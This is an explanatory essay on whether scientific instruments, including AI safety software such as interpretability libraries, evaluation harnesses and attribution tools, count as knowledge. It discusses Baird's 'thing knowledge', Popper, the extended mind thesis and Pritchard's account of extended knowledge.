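# Scientific instruments as knowledge, and whether building AI safety tools adds to knowledge

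## What are the instruments of AI safety research, and why ask whether they count as knowledge?

A scientific instrument is a device built to produce, record or measure something for research, such as a telescope, thermometer or particle detector. AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence could cause harm and how to prevent it, and most of its instruments are computer programs. Researchers use them to run an AI system under set conditions, record what happens inside it, or score its output. This software is generally called safety tooling.

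Philosophers disagree about what instruments contribute to science. On the usual view, instruments supply evidence, and the knowledge lies in the statements scientists base on that evidence. The philosopher Davis Baird argued in *Thing Knowledge* (2004) that instruments are themselves scientific knowledge. If he is right, and if his argument extends to software, someone who builds a good safety tool adds to knowledge by building it, rather than only helping other people add to it. Careers and budgets can depend on whether building tools counts as a contribution to knowledge.

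### Language models, and why anyone looks inside them

Much current safety research concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes some text and computes a score for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A chatbot writes by choosing a high-scoring word, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation.

Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe how a language model gets from text to scores for the next word. The model first turns each word into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them, so the numbers for "plays" can come to reflect that a nearby word was "Jordan". A final step turns the result into the scores. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. They differ from one input to the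 next, and anyone with a copy of the model and the right software can read all of them.

Developers don't program a language model's abilities by hand. They set up a training process that adjusts the model's internal settings, often billions of them, until it predicts text well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases the developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to work them out. Sometimes a mechanism turns out to be fairly simple. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, a component called an induction head links the new "Aunt" to the old one and copies forward the word that followed it, which makes "Sally" a likely continuation.

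Safety researchers care about mechanisms because a model can behave well for the wrong reasons. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a model does well on anglers' snapshots but might well fail on a fish in the sea. The worry is more serious with language models. Developers commonly train them on people's ratings of their answers, and Sawant and Krejčí note that this can produce desirable behaviour on the surface without guaranteeing that the underlying reasoning is safe. Researchers want to spot internal signs of dangerous behaviour early and predict what a model will do in untested situations.

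They are some way from doing either reliably, so they also test what models do. In one such test, called an evaluation, researchers give a model a fixed set of tasks and judge its responses. An evaluation becomes a benchmark when many groups adopt the same tasks and scoring rule so that they can compare models.

### Three families of tool

An interpretability library is code that lets researchers read and change a model's activations. The main example here is TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda created in 2022 after leaving the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It can load more than 9,000 openly available language models. Researchers can use it to store any activation, and to edit, remove or replace activations while the model is running. Nanda says he wrote it out of frustration that there was excellent free software for training and using models but very little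 for studying their internals.

A typical use is to find out how a small network does one particular job. In 2023 Nanda and four co-authors published a study, done with the help of TransformerLens, of a network that had learned to do addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve if the total went past twelve. The network instead used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. The researchers understood this only after taking the network apart.

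An evaluation harness is code that gives a model tasks, runs it under set conditions and scores the results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has made its harness, *Inspect*, free for anyone to use. An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset of questions with target answers, a "solver" that puts the questions to the model with any prompting or extra tools the researcher wants, and a "scorer" that marks the replies.

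The documentation's worked example is the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to test whether a person can recognize that someone else holds a false belief. In one item, a sweater is in a bucket, Noah leaves the patio, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The item asks where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the correct answer is the pantry, because she put it there. If it asked about Noah, who missed the move, the correct answer would be the bucket. Models tend to answer such questions in full sentences, so the example uses a language model to grade them. The UK AI Security Institute now supplies more than 200 ready-made evaluations with the package.

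An attribution tool is code that traces an output back to the internal features, inputs or training examples it came from, and estimates how much each contributed. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two members of Anthropic's fellowship programme, developed one such tool, circuit-tracer, which Anthropic released in May 2025. In *Circuit-Tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues say that the existing software for finding, displaying and checking a model's internal circuits was complex and scattered across several libraries. Their tool combines these jobs. For a given prompt, it draws a graph of features, which are patterns in the activations that seem to stand for something recognisable. Links in the graph show which features led to which others and finally to the output.

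Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) reports using the tools on two small open models to study, among other things, multi-step reasoning, where the answer depends on an intermediate fact that the question leaves out. A researcher can then alter a feature and check whether the output changes as expected from the graph the tools produce. Anthropic says these graphs reveal a model's steps only "partially".

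These families overlap. People do attribution by hand in TransformerLens, for instance, and circuit-tracer has to compute activations before it can trace anything.

### The usual view of instruments

A working scientist would probably say that the knowledge in the clock-arithmetic study is in the published paper. The TransformerLens library helped, but the finding is the statement that the network adds using Fourier transforms, and that statement would still be true if TransformerLens disappeared tomorrow.

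The logical empiricists, who dominated the philosophy of science in the middle of the 20th century, gave this attitude its most exact form. They thought of a theory as a system of sentences. Only a sentence can follow from or contradict another sentence, so they reasoned that scientists must test a theory against sentences that report observations rather than against the observed things themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives Carl Hempel's examples of what these sentences could report: a pointer lining up with a mark on a dial, or the clicking of an amplifier connected to a Geiger counter. The instruments in these examples serve only to prompt a sentence that any competent bystander could check.

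On this account, an instrument's authority depends on theory. A doctor who takes a thermometer reading as evidence of a fever is relying on the claim that a thermometer of this type, used in this way, indicates body temperature well enough. If that claim is false, the reading is worthless, whether or not she has ever thought about it. Similarly, a researcher can learn very little from an Inspect score until somebody has stated what the tasks were and given a reason to think that they measure what they should. This is a strong point in favour of the usual view, and anyone who wants to credit instruments with more has to take it into account.

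From the 1960s on, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend argued against the logical empiricists that observations already depend on theory and so cannot serve as a neutral check on it. Even the simplest thermometer reading, they said, presupposes a theoretical concept of temperature. But both sides were still arguing about sentences that report observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) notes that neither tried to explain how experiments produce those reports, because neither thought there was anything interesting to explain. *Instruments in Science*, in A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology, says this tradition treated experiment as "a mere data-provider". Pitt (2005), in *Davis Baird*, a review of Baird's book, calls the whole field "obsessed with theory".

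### New experimentalism

In the 1980s a number of philosophers began to study what happens in laboratories. The best-known of their books, Ian Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* (1983), is most famous for the claim that "experimentation has a life of its own". Caroline Herschel found comets, and Humphry Davy noticed the gas that algae give off, without any theory of what they were looking at. Hacking's favourite instrument was the microscope. When Ernst Abbe showed how much it depends on diffraction, the accepted theory of the microscope changed drastically, but people went on trusting the images. Hacking thought they had good reason to, because microscopists can intervene by staining a cell or injecting fluid into it, and they see the change they expect. Microscopes that work on quite different physical principles also show the same pattern of dots in the same cells, which would be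 a preposterous coincidence if the dots were artefacts of the instruments. In 1989 Robert Ackermann named this line of work new experimentalism. Deborah Mayo, another philosopher associated with it, writes in *Philosophy of Scientific Experiment* (Error Statistics, 2023) that experimenters seek knowledge of what to expect "were specific interventions carried out", and that they may spend years collecting it with no theory to test.

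Scholars dispute how new the "new experimentalism" was and whether it was ever one movement. Simons and Vagelli, in *Were experiments ever neglected?*, point to earlier philosophers of experiment such as Gaston Bachelard and Hugo Dingler, who in 1928 was already claiming that nobody before him had written a real philosophy of experiment. *We have never been 'new experimentalists'* argues that the 1980s writers shared little beyond an emphasis on experiment as something people construct, and disagreed about what followed from it. A more important limit for the question of instruments is that Hacking's claim is about experimenting, which is an activity. One can accept it fully and still think that the microscope is only a tool and that the knowledge belongs to the microscopist. The idea that the apparatus itself is knowledge needs a further argument, which Baird set out to supply.

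### What depends on the answer

Universities, journals and funders exist in large part to reward contributions to knowledge, so it matters what they recognise as one. A researcher who spends two years on a finding can publish it and list it on an application for a post or a grant. Two years spent making a library load more models, fixing its errors and answering its users' questions are harder to list. How badly reviewers and funders treat such work is disputed, but the builders of safety tools want it to count. The TransformerLens page provides a ready-made citation with authors and a year, as a paper would have, and Inspect's documentation has one too. The developers of circuit-tracer went further and wrote a paper about their tool.

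The standard can also be too loose. If every piece of research software counted as a contribution to knowledge, a hiring committee would have to give credit for a weekend script that repackages someone else's code, and the label would no longer distinguish some software from the rest. A useful answer has to separate tools that deserve credit from tools that don't, and explain why.

The philosophy of experiment is itself an example of how recognition can help work survive. *We have never been 'new experimentalists'* compares approaches to experiment that were very similar in content, and attributes the survival of some and the neglect of others to whether they had journals, societies, university courses and jobs to support them. Software is, if anything, more vulnerable to a lack of support than ideas are, because a program that nobody maintains tends to stop working as the systems around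 it change, while a forgotten argument can still be read fifty years later. An unmaintained program can also develop errors while it still runs, and these pass into the results of everyone who uses it.

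## What does it mean to say that an instrument is knowledge?

Baird (1997), in *Scientific Instrument Making, Epistemology, and the Conflict between Gift and Commodity Economies*, says that instruments are themselves elements of knowledge, apart from the people who use them and any papers those people go on to write. In his view, instruments and theories have equal standing as knowledge but differ in form. A theory expresses what people know about the world in sentences and equations, and an instrument expresses it in metal, glass and wire.

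Baird developed this view in a series of articles and then in his 2004 book *Thing Knowledge*, which won the German Chemical Society's Paul Bunge Prize in 2006. Much of the argument rests on his main example, a spectrometer sold by Baird Associates, the instrument company that his father and two other young physicists founded in 1936. Baird discloses the connection and says he doesn't think it leads him to inflate the company's importance. Cornelius Borck (2005), who reviewed the book in German, thinks the family connection helped, because it gave Baird private sources and the book its strongest arguments. The connection also gives readers some reason to ask whether the example is typical.

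In *Thing Knowledge*, Baird blames the neglect of instruments on "text bias": philosophers and historians work in words, so they describe knowledge as if it came only in words. One of his targets is Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar's *Laboratory Life* (1979), which describes a laboratory as taking in animals, chemicals, mail and energy and producing articles. Baird calls this picture a travesty, because laboratories also send each other things. William Thomson sent electric coils to colleagues as part of his work on measuring the ohm, and biologists exchange enzymes and prepared animals. Text bias could explain why philosophers overlooked instruments, but it doesn't show that their view of knowledge is false, so the case for counting instruments as knowledge has to rest on the instruments themselves.

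### Models, working devices and measuring instruments

Instruments do quite different jobs, and Baird thinks that they are knowledge in different ways, so he sorts them into three kinds.

Models are the easiest kind of instrument for a traditional philosopher to accept as knowledge, because they represent things, as theories do. The parts of James Watson and Francis Crick's ball-and-stick model of DNA stand for parts of the molecule, and anyone can ask whether the model's parts are in the right places.

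Other devices produce an effect without representing anything. The book opens with the motor that the English scientist Michael Faraday built in September 1821. A magnet stands upright in a bath of mercury, and a wire hangs above it with one end in the liquid. When current flows through all three, the wire circles the magnet. Baird says a device like this has "working knowledge". As Pitt reports the idea, someone has moved the knowledge of how to produce an effect from human hands into an object that behaves reliably. The cyclotron, a particle accelerator, is another such device. Borck describes how Ernest Lawrence built ever larger ones at Berkeley from 1930. Each increase in size brought unpredictable technical problems and new phenomena, and studying those phenomena led to more tinkering with the machine.

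Measuring instruments both produce an effect reliably and represent something. A thermometer's liquid must rise by the same amount for each degree the temperature rises, and its height represents the temperature because someone has marked a scale beside it. Baird doesn't claim that his three kinds cover every instrument.

### Davenport's motor

Thomas Davenport was a Vermont blacksmith with little schooling and no training in electromagnetism. After seeing a demonstration of an electromagnet made by the physicist Joseph Henry, he built an electric motor out of wire, iron and wood. He patented it in 1837, and it ran well enough to drive a printing press. Baird's 2002 article *Thing Knowledge* says Davenport has a claim to having built the first such motor. The motor failed commercially, largely because there were no good batteries to run it.

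Baird says that Davenport contributed to our knowledge of electromagnetism, and that his contribution was the motor itself. Davenport evidently understood something about how electricity and magnetism work together, or he could not have built it. By Baird's account, he could not have put this understanding into words. He learned it from one object, thought it through in mental images, and expressed it by making another object. If only sentences could be contributions to knowledge, Davenport would have contributed nothing until somebody else described his motor, which Baird thinks is wrong.

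Baird holds that Davenport's motor bore his knowledge as surely as Oersted's speculations bore Oersted's. One objection is that the knowledge was in Davenport's head and hands, and the motor is only evidence of it. But Oersted's writings on his 1820 discovery that an electric current affects a magnet were also the product of what he had in his head, and most people still say that those writings contain knowledge. Anyone who says this of the writings but not of the motor needs a reason for treating them differently. The reason can't be that writings contain sentences, because whether knowledge has to come in sentences is the point in dispute.

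Davenport may have learned part of what he knew from words, since a demonstration usually comes with some talk. Faraday's motor raises the same difficulty. He shipped ready-made copies to colleagues so that people without his manual skill could see the rotation for themselves, and within six months Peter Barlow had built a version with a star-shaped wheel. But Faraday also published papers and wrote letters about the discovery, so it is hard to say how much of its spread was due to the objects. Both cases still show that a person can add something new to science by making a thing when those involved have no agreed explanation of how it works.

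### The Dow spectrometer

Baird's most detailed case is a measuring instrument. Every chemical element, when heated enough to glow, gives off light at its own particular wavelengths. A spectrograph passes the light through a narrow slit and then through a prism or a grating, which spreads the wavelengths apart into a row of bright lines. The position of a line shows which element is present, and its brightness shows how much.

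Baird's *Encapsulating Knowledge* (1998) describes how engineers at the Dow Chemical Company turned this into an instrument for the factory floor. By 1943 Dow was producing large quantities of magnesium alloy for aircraft. The alloy needed calcium within a very narrow range, because with too little it would not roll properly and with too much it burned when welded. Traditional chemical analysis took days and photographing the spectrum took hours. People called these "post-mortem methods" because they gave results only after Dow had poured the metal, which it might then have to scrap.

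Jason Saunderson of Dow proposed replacing the photographic film with photomultiplier tubes, which were then less than ten years old. A photomultiplier tube has a plate, the cathode, that gives off electrons when light strikes it. The tube amplifies this tiny current more than two million times. A tube at the position of each important line turns the line's brightness into an electric current, so there is no film to develop. Saunderson, Victor Caldecourt and Eugene Peterson started building in January 1944 and had a working instrument by September.

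Two of their problems matter for the philosophy, and the first was storing the current. Each tube fed a condenser, a component that holds electric charge, and the charge that built up during a run recorded how bright the line was. A condenser that leaked would lose part of the reading, and one that kept old charge would carry part of one sample's reading into the next. Saunderson and Caldecourt tested the best condensers on the market, found them inadequate, and developed a new one insulated with polystyrene, a plastic Dow made itself.

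The other problem was that the tubes gave different readings for the same light depending on where it landed on the cathode. A tiny shift in the position of a spectral line caused a large change in the output. Saunderson did not know why, but he was able to fix the problem without finding its cause. He put a plate of ground quartz in front of the cathode, which blurred the line and spread the light over the whole surface, and the readings became steady.

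Within a month of being installed in the foundry basement, the instrument was analysing 4,000 magnesium samples a month. Dow licensed Baird Associates to make and sell it in 1947, and by the 1950s metal producers used such instruments widely.

The instrument also changed who did the work. With film, a trained analyst had to use a densitometer to measure how dark each line was, then calculate the concentration. The new instrument showed the percentage of each element on a dial, as Baird explains in *Encapsulating knowledge* (2000), his longer history of the spectrometer. Sociologists of technology would say that this "de-skilled" the job, but Baird replies that the skill moved into the instrument, which Dow's engineers had "skilled."

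An analyst with a film and a densitometer surely knows something about how to find calcium in magnesium. The spectrometer does the same job faster and, for many elements, more accurately. But doing the job of someone who knows how is not obviously the same as knowing how. A river that carries logs downstream can replace a driver who knows the route, but the river doesn't know it. Baird needs an account of knowledge that includes the spectrometer but not the river.

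### The argument, step by step

Many philosophers define knowledge as justified true belief, or start from that definition and refine it. I know that the train leaves at nine if I believe it, it is true, and I have good reason to believe it. A spectrometer is not a belief, so it cannot be knowledge under this definition. Baird therefore starts by dropping the belief requirement.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that scientific knowledge exists mainly outside anyone's mind. *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* (Popper, 1968) placed it in what he called, for want of a better name, "the third world". *Three Worlds* (Popper, 1978) proposed that the universe has at least three parts that interact. World 1 is the physical world of rocks and trees. World 2 is the world of thoughts and experiences. World 3 holds the contents of thought once they have been expressed, such as published theories,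 the problems people have found in them and the arguments about them. By Popper's minimal test, a book belongs to World 3 if someone could in principle understand it, even if nobody is reading it. If everyone who understood a theorem died, a later mathematician could still learn it from the proof in the library.

Baird adopts Popper's World 3 and puts instruments into it. Popper tied World 3 to language, especially to describing and arguing, and a spectrometer neither describes nor argues. But Baird points to a passage in which Popper compares theories with honeycombs and spiders' webs. Popper calls these "exosomatic" tools, meaning they work like bodily organs but lie outside the body. He says theories and organs are both tentative adaptations to the world. Baird says a spectrometer is surely an exosomatic tool too. Pitt, who otherwise admires the book, thinks this step solves the problem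 "by fiat".

The step has more behind it than a passing comparison, because Popper also had an account of how things get into World 3. He summed it up in a short formula:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

A problem (P₁) leads someone to propose a tentative theory (TT). Others find and remove its mistakes (error elimination, EE), which leads to a new problem (P₂). The Dow project fits this pattern closely. The problem was to measure the calcium in the molten alloy before anyone poured it, and the tentative solution was to replace film with tubes. Testing showed that the condensers leaked and that the tubes were sensitive to position, and the engineers fixed both errors. The new problem was that the instrument could analyse only the elements chosen in advance. Baird concludes that making an instrument takes the same kind of trial and error as making a theory, and that the fit between the finished instrument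 and its job expresses knowledge of that job.

However, error requires a standard. A theory is in error when it is false, but an instrument can't be false, because it doesn't describe anything. As Baird puts it, "Instruments do not describe; they perform". So he needs a standard that guides the making of instruments as truth guides the making of theories, and he proposes function. Roughly, an artefact bears knowledge when it dependably does what its maker built it to do.

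Baird finds a hint of this in ordinary speech. A bicycle mechanic calls a wheel "true" when it spins without wobbling, and a rider can't depend on a wheel that is "out of true." Idioms prove very little about knowledge, however, and Baird's main argument is that truth matters to science because it does certain things for us, and that a working function does the same things.

### Five things that truths and functions both provide

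Baird illustrates what truth does with an encyclopedia entry on plutonium, which gives the atomic number, 94, and the half-lives of some of the isotopes. A reader can use these figures without knowing how anyone established them, or that Glenn Seaborg discovered the element in 1940 in a cyclotron at Berkeley. From examples like this Baird draws five ideals: detachment, efficacy, longevity, connection and objectivity. He calls them ideals because he doesn't expect any particular truth to meet all five perfectly, since scientists have given up many propositions that they once accepted. He says only that we have better reason to depend on an accepted scientific truth than on somebody's opinion.

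Detachment means that people can use a piece of knowledge away from where it originated, as the reader of the encyclopedia does. The photomultiplier tube in the spectrometer is a good example. The electronics company RCA developed it in the late 1930s, in a research programme unrelated to magnesium, and Dow's engineers could use it to sense light in a foundry. Manufacturing standards were loose, so they had to check each tube individually, but a tube that passed could go into the instrument. The metalworkers who used the finished spectrometer might have had no idea how it sensed light.

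Efficacy means that people can depend on the knowledge when they use it. This is almost true by definition for artefacts, because people build them to get something done. The foundry depended on the spectrometer for thousands of samples a month. When the commercial condensers were inadequate, the engineers had to develop a better one or give up the project.

The third ideal, longevity, looks like the hardest for a machine to meet, since machines, unlike theorems, wear out. Baird admits this but says that a machine has to last for a reasonable time to be useful, and that engineers can often measure how long. The approved tubes kept working as expected, sample after sample. He also thinks machines make the ideal easier to understand, because everyone already accepts that they are imperfect and cost money to improve. People make similar trade-offs with theories. Physicists still use Newton's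 mechanics because it is easier to use than the more accurate theories that replaced it.

Connection means that knowledge relates people to the world. Just as a true statement connects how we think things are with how they are, a function connects how we want an artefact to behave with its actual behaviour. For example, Saunderson wanted a number on a dial to follow the amount of calcium in a sample, and eventually it did.

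The comparison looks weakest on this ideal. A belief that disagrees with the world is wrong and has to change, whereas a machine has to change when it doesn't do what its maker wants. A maker who gets a machine to do what he wants has clearly succeeded at something, but it is less clear that he has found anything out.

Baird's fifth ideal, objectivity, partly answers this worry. It means that the world has priority over anyone's wishes. In his example, he may wish that his computer's network circuit weren't broken, and may even reload the software as though it weren't, but if it is broken he will have to replace it. Similarly, Saunderson's team would presumably have preferred to buy condensers off the shelf, but the condensers leaked. To make the instrument work, the team had to find out what the materials would and wouldn't do, and accept the answer. The world therefore constrains a maker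 at every step except the choice of goal.

### Why Baird wants a "thin" idea of function

The word "function" usually implies a purpose. The heart's function is to pump blood, and a corkscrew's function is to remove corks because someone designed it for that. Baird calls this a thick notion of function and tries to avoid relying on it, for several reasons he illustrates from the history of instruments.

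A designer's intentions are often hard to recover from the object, and users also find uses for devices that the designers never had in mind. Photomultiplier tubes, for example, produce a small current even in complete darkness. Their makers would have called it noise, but engineers later used it to generate signals for jamming radar, and others used the tubes to check for defective fuses in grenades. Sometimes a designer's intention rests on a mistake. M. S. Livingston, who worked on the early cyclotrons, focused the particle beam by adding thin pieces of metal to the magnet. He thought he was correcting irregularities in a magnetic field that ought to be uniform. He was wrong, but the beam still focused. If the knowledge in an instrument depended on what its maker had in mind, it would be hard to say what knowledge Livingston's cyclotron contained.

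Judging how well an instrument serves its purpose is difficult too. The direct-reading spectrometer was faster than its rivals and needed less labour, but it was bigger, more expensive, less flexible and, for some elements, less accurate. Whether it was better depended on what the buyer wanted.

Baird borrows an idea from mathematics, where a function is a set of ordered pairs, each joining an input to an output. The squaring function pairs 2 with 4 and 3 with 9, and we can define it without saying what it is for. In this thin sense, an instrument has a function if it reliably pairs inputs with outputs.

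The quartz plate is an example. Suppose s(x) is how strongly a tube responds to light landing at point x on its cathode. A narrow line of brightness I landing at x then produces an output of I × s(x). The line may land at a slightly different x each time, so the same brightness can give many different outputs, and the tube has no single function from brightness to current. The plate spreads the light over the whole cathode, so the output is roughly I times the average of s, which is the same wherever the line lands. Each brightness now has one output, or very nearly. Saunderson's measured curve of output against the line's position was much flatter with the plate, though not perfectly flat. Baird accepts that functions made out of materials fall short of the mathematical ideal, but he says the designer was clearly aiming for a flat line.

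This account can credit Saunderson with making a dependable function even though he could not explain the fault he was curing. It still relies on purposes, though. A dial stuck on one number pairs every input with the same output with perfect reliability, but a foundry can't learn anything about calcium from it. We can't explain what is wrong with the dial without mentioning that it is there to distinguish samples with different amounts of calcium. Baird accepts that functions have some link with human purposes, and says only that he can do without a detailed analysis of it. He somewhat reluctantly requires that someone crafted the artefact, because otherwise spiders' webs might count as knowledge too, but he doesn't require that the maker understood it.

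### What the thesis adds to "instruments are useful"

Someone who holds the usual view can agree that spectrometers are useful, that chemists learned a great deal by using them, and that the foundry could not have managed without one. On this view, the spectrometer is a valuable means of getting knowledge, as a good library building is a valuable means of keeping books.

Baird claims that instruments are part of scientific knowledge. On his view, Davenport had already added to knowledge when his motor ran, whereas the usual view is that he had made a useful machine that might have led others to knowledge. Baird also says that words often support the instrument, as when somebody writes down how to operate it or why people should trust it.

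Whether an instrument is knowledge affects what is lost when it is thrown away. Baird describes doing historical research at the Baird Associates plant and learning that, two months earlier, someone had returned the company's first infrared recording spectrophotometer, made in the 1940s, and the company had junked it. If instruments are only means, the company threw out an old tool that better ones had long since replaced, perhaps with some sentimental value, but if Baird is right, it was closer to throwing out a manuscript. He complains that historians have preserved the records of the century's great theories well but have done much less for its instruments.

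A theory spreads through cheap printed copies, but knowledge in the form of a spectrometer spreads only if somebody builds more spectrometers, which is expensive. Baird therefore also treats manufacturing and selling instruments as partly a way of distributing knowledge. A program costs almost nothing to copy, which is one reason to ask separately whether his thesis fits software. In his father's company, research and development was hard to separate from manufacturing, because instrument sales had to pay for development. He adds that people are still tempted to treat research and development as the stage where all the knowledge is made, and manufacturing as mere business.

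Not everyone who thinks instruments can be knowledge accepts Baird's argument for it. Charbonneau (2010), in *Extended Thing Knowledge*, argues that there is no need to drop belief from the definition of knowledge. If a scientist's mind can extend into the objects they think with, as some philosophers of mind hold, then certain material models can be justified true beliefs outside the brain. This argument would suit Watson and Crick's model better than it would suit a spectrometer.

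### Instruments that outlast theories

Pitt considers the historical argument the strongest part of Baird's case. According to this argument, scientists build knowledge into instruments over time in a way that lets the instruments survive when theories change. If instruments only served theories, we would expect them to lose their authority when those theories were abandoned.

Faraday's motor supports this. In 1821 scientists disagreed considerably over why the wire went round, but nobody denied that it did. The explanations have since changed, but Baird notes that any explanation still has to account for the rotation. Livingston's cyclotron also kept its focused beam after the reasoning behind its metal pieces turned out to be mistaken. Clark University's *Thing Knowledge*, a short summary of the book, adds that an instrument can also be developed before the theories it outlives.

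The same pattern appears on a larger scale. In the middle of the 20th century, instruments such as the direct-reading spectrometer transformed chemical analysis, reducing work that had taken days to minutes. Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific change, the best known, describes revolutions in which a crisis in one theory leads scientists to adopt another. Borck points out that the spread of these instruments doesn't fit this account, because no crisis came before it and no major change of theory followed. A historian who counted only theories would therefore see little change in this period.

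A defender of the usual view can reasonably reply that sentences also survive changes of theory. "A wire carrying a current will circle a magnet in a bath of mercury" was true in 1821 and is true now, whatever anyone thinks about the underlying physics. Perhaps this modest sentence is what lasts, and the motor is just a convenient way to check it.

Baird agrees that the motor supports the sentence, but denies that the sentence contains everything the motor contains. Faraday knew from experience how hard it was to interpret other people's descriptions of experiments and to build even a simple device that worked reliably. Someone who has read the sentence may still be unable to make a wire go round a magnet, whereas someone who has the motor can do it by connecting a battery, and can take the motor apart to see how Faraday arranged the pieces. Someone who holds the usual view can call this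 extra part skill, or information about construction, and say that it becomes knowledge only when a person acquires it.

Baird also limits his claim by saying that his arguments "have to be understood historically" and that he is not arguing for the timeless importance of instruments. The thesis is mainly about present-day science and technology, after a mid-20th-century change in which, on his account, scientists themselves came to recognise how central instruments were to their work.

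## Can a thing hold knowledge if it believes nothing?

Baird has to drop the belief requirement to count instruments as knowledge, which is not how philosophers usually begin. Faulkner (2022), in *Collective and extended knowledge*, says that the study of knowledge naturally starts by assuming that knowledge is a state of an individual's mind.

The usual definition of knowledge includes belief for a good reason. Suppose a medical library holds a true and well-supported account of a disease, and a doctor who works next door has never read it. She doesn't know what is in it. Belief links a truth to the particular person who knows it. If an instrument is knowledge, it seems fair to ask whose knowledge it is.

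Baird readily gives up belief, which he never thought essential to knowledge. He is more reluctant to give up justification and truth, but he doesn't require even theories to be literally true. He quotes a slogan from the tradition of Popper and his colleague Imre Lakatos, "Every theory is born refuted". If scientific knowledge had to be strictly true, most theories wouldn't count as knowledge, and neither would the motor.

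Dropping belief also looks less odd if we think of what science knows rather than what one scientist knows. *Mapping (very) social epistemology* discusses an example from the philosopher Alexander Bird. Dr N publishes a discovery in an easily available journal covered by the main indexing services. Later, Professor O rediscovers it while searching for something of the kind for her own research. Bird thinks what counts is whether the scientific community had access to the discovery, which would mean that science knew it in the years between. Access comes in degrees, and he treats ancient Greek learning as a borderline case during the Middle Ages, when European scholars could reach it only through infrequent exchanges with the Islamic scholars who had preserved it.

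*Mapping (very) social epistemology* objects that access isn't enough for science to know a claim. Many claims that nobody has considered would be easy to infer for anyone who thought about the question. They are as accessible as Dr N's paper, yet science doesn't know them. But Dr N did some work and left the result where others could find it, as Davenport did with his motor. Nobody has done that for the claims that haven't been considered.

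So anyone who counts the forgotten paper as knowledge can't dismiss the motor just because nobody believes it. A strict critic can consistently dismiss both by saying that a paper is only ink until a reader understands it. But this is a weaker objection to Baird than it seems, because he claims that instruments and theories are equals, and the critic treats them equally.

One remaining difference between the paper and the motor is that Professor O can believe what the paper says, but nobody can believe a motor. Baird would answer that a motor bears a different kind of knowledge, and introductions to epistemology commonly distinguish knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. But this distinction doesn't fully answer the objection, because a thing can do something without knowing how to do it, as a river carries logs downstream without knowing the route.

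### Beliefs outside the brain

Charbonneau's proposal to keep belief as a requirement for knowledge, and to count some material models as beliefs outside the brain, relies on an idea that the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers published in 1998. In their example, Otto, a man with dementia, writes important information in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while someone else would remember it. Clark and Chalmers argue that if a process would count as thinking when it happened in the head, it still counts when part of it happens elsewhere. They conclude that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he opened the notebook.

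This can't apply to every scrap of paper. Duncan Pritchard's *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge* (2022) lists three conditions that Clark later proposed. The notebook must be reliably available, and Otto must typically use it. He must accept what it contains more or less automatically. He must also be able to find the information easily when he needs it.

Watson and Crick's model of DNA shows how an instrument might work this way. A person trying to picture how the molecule's parts fit together soon loses track, but the model keeps every part in place while its builder thinks about the next one. Charbonneau calls this "subjective thing knowledge" because it belongs to somebody. Baird's thing knowledge is objective, meaning that the scientific community maintains it and no individual has to hold it.

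Charbonneau's approach meets the requirement that knowledge have a believer, but it doesn't place the knowledge in the object regardless of who is using it, as Baird wanted. If the model is knowledge because it is part of Crick's mind, then it presumably stops being knowledge when he stops thinking with it, and in a museum case it is just wire and metal plates.

Clark's conditions also fit research poorly. Otto is right to trust his notebook without checking it, but it would have been a mistake to automatically trust Watson and Crick's first model of DNA, which wrongly had three strands. In *What "extended me" knows*, Clark (2015) describes a related tension. The more a tool looks like part of the mind's machinery, the less it looks like something a person can use with skill and judgement, because people exercise judgement on things they are aware of. His solution is that the brain does some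 of its checking without awareness. That may work for Otto, but it describes calibrating a spectrometer poorly, because people do that deliberately.

Other philosophers think that the extended mind thesis attributes far too many beliefs to people. *Extended cognition and the explosion of knowledge* (2014) argues that people who routinely look things up on their phones would have millions of beliefs, including ones about the birth dates of Moroccan politicians, and that the conditions meant to rule this out are flawed. A review of the essay collection *Extended Epistemology* describes a thought experiment by Kenneth Aizawa in which Opie goes to class, studies hard and gets 92 in the exam, while Otis does no work, copies the material onto notecards and brings them with him. Most teachers would say that Otis doesn't know the material, even while he is holding the cards.

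### Whose skill explains the success?

Pritchard assumes that minds can extend beyond the body, and asks when a scientist's use of an instrument is an example of this. He thinks a person knows something when she has a true belief and her own cognitive skill is a significant part of why she got it right. If a brain lesion happened to give someone reliably true beliefs, those beliefs wouldn't be knowledge, because they didn't come from skill.

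Pritchard's main example is an astronomer mapping deep space with the Hubble telescope. She has to know how to operate and aim it and how to interpret the data. At first the skill is in her head and the telescope is an external aid. Pritchard calls the result technologically facilitated knowledge, and says the normal use of scientific instruments produces this kind. With enough practice, she might use the telescope about as fluently as her eyes, and might talk about "seeing" the cosmos through it. The telescope is then part of the process by which she knows things, and Pritchard calls the knowledge technologically extended.

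In both cases the astronomer is the one who knows. The telescope is at most part of how she knows, so Pritchard's account doesn't support the claim that the telescope is knowledge. But his account does leave room for crediting the telescope's builders. Pritchard requires the knower's skill to be a significant part of the explanation for her true belief, though not necessarily the largest part. He needs this condition to be loose because people learn so much from each other. A researcher may rely on a colleague to report the calibration readings for her equipment. If she knows the colleague's record and would notice an obvious mistake, she knows what the readings are, although the colleague did most of the work. By the same reasoning, most of the credit for an astronomer's discovery could belong to the telescope's builders.

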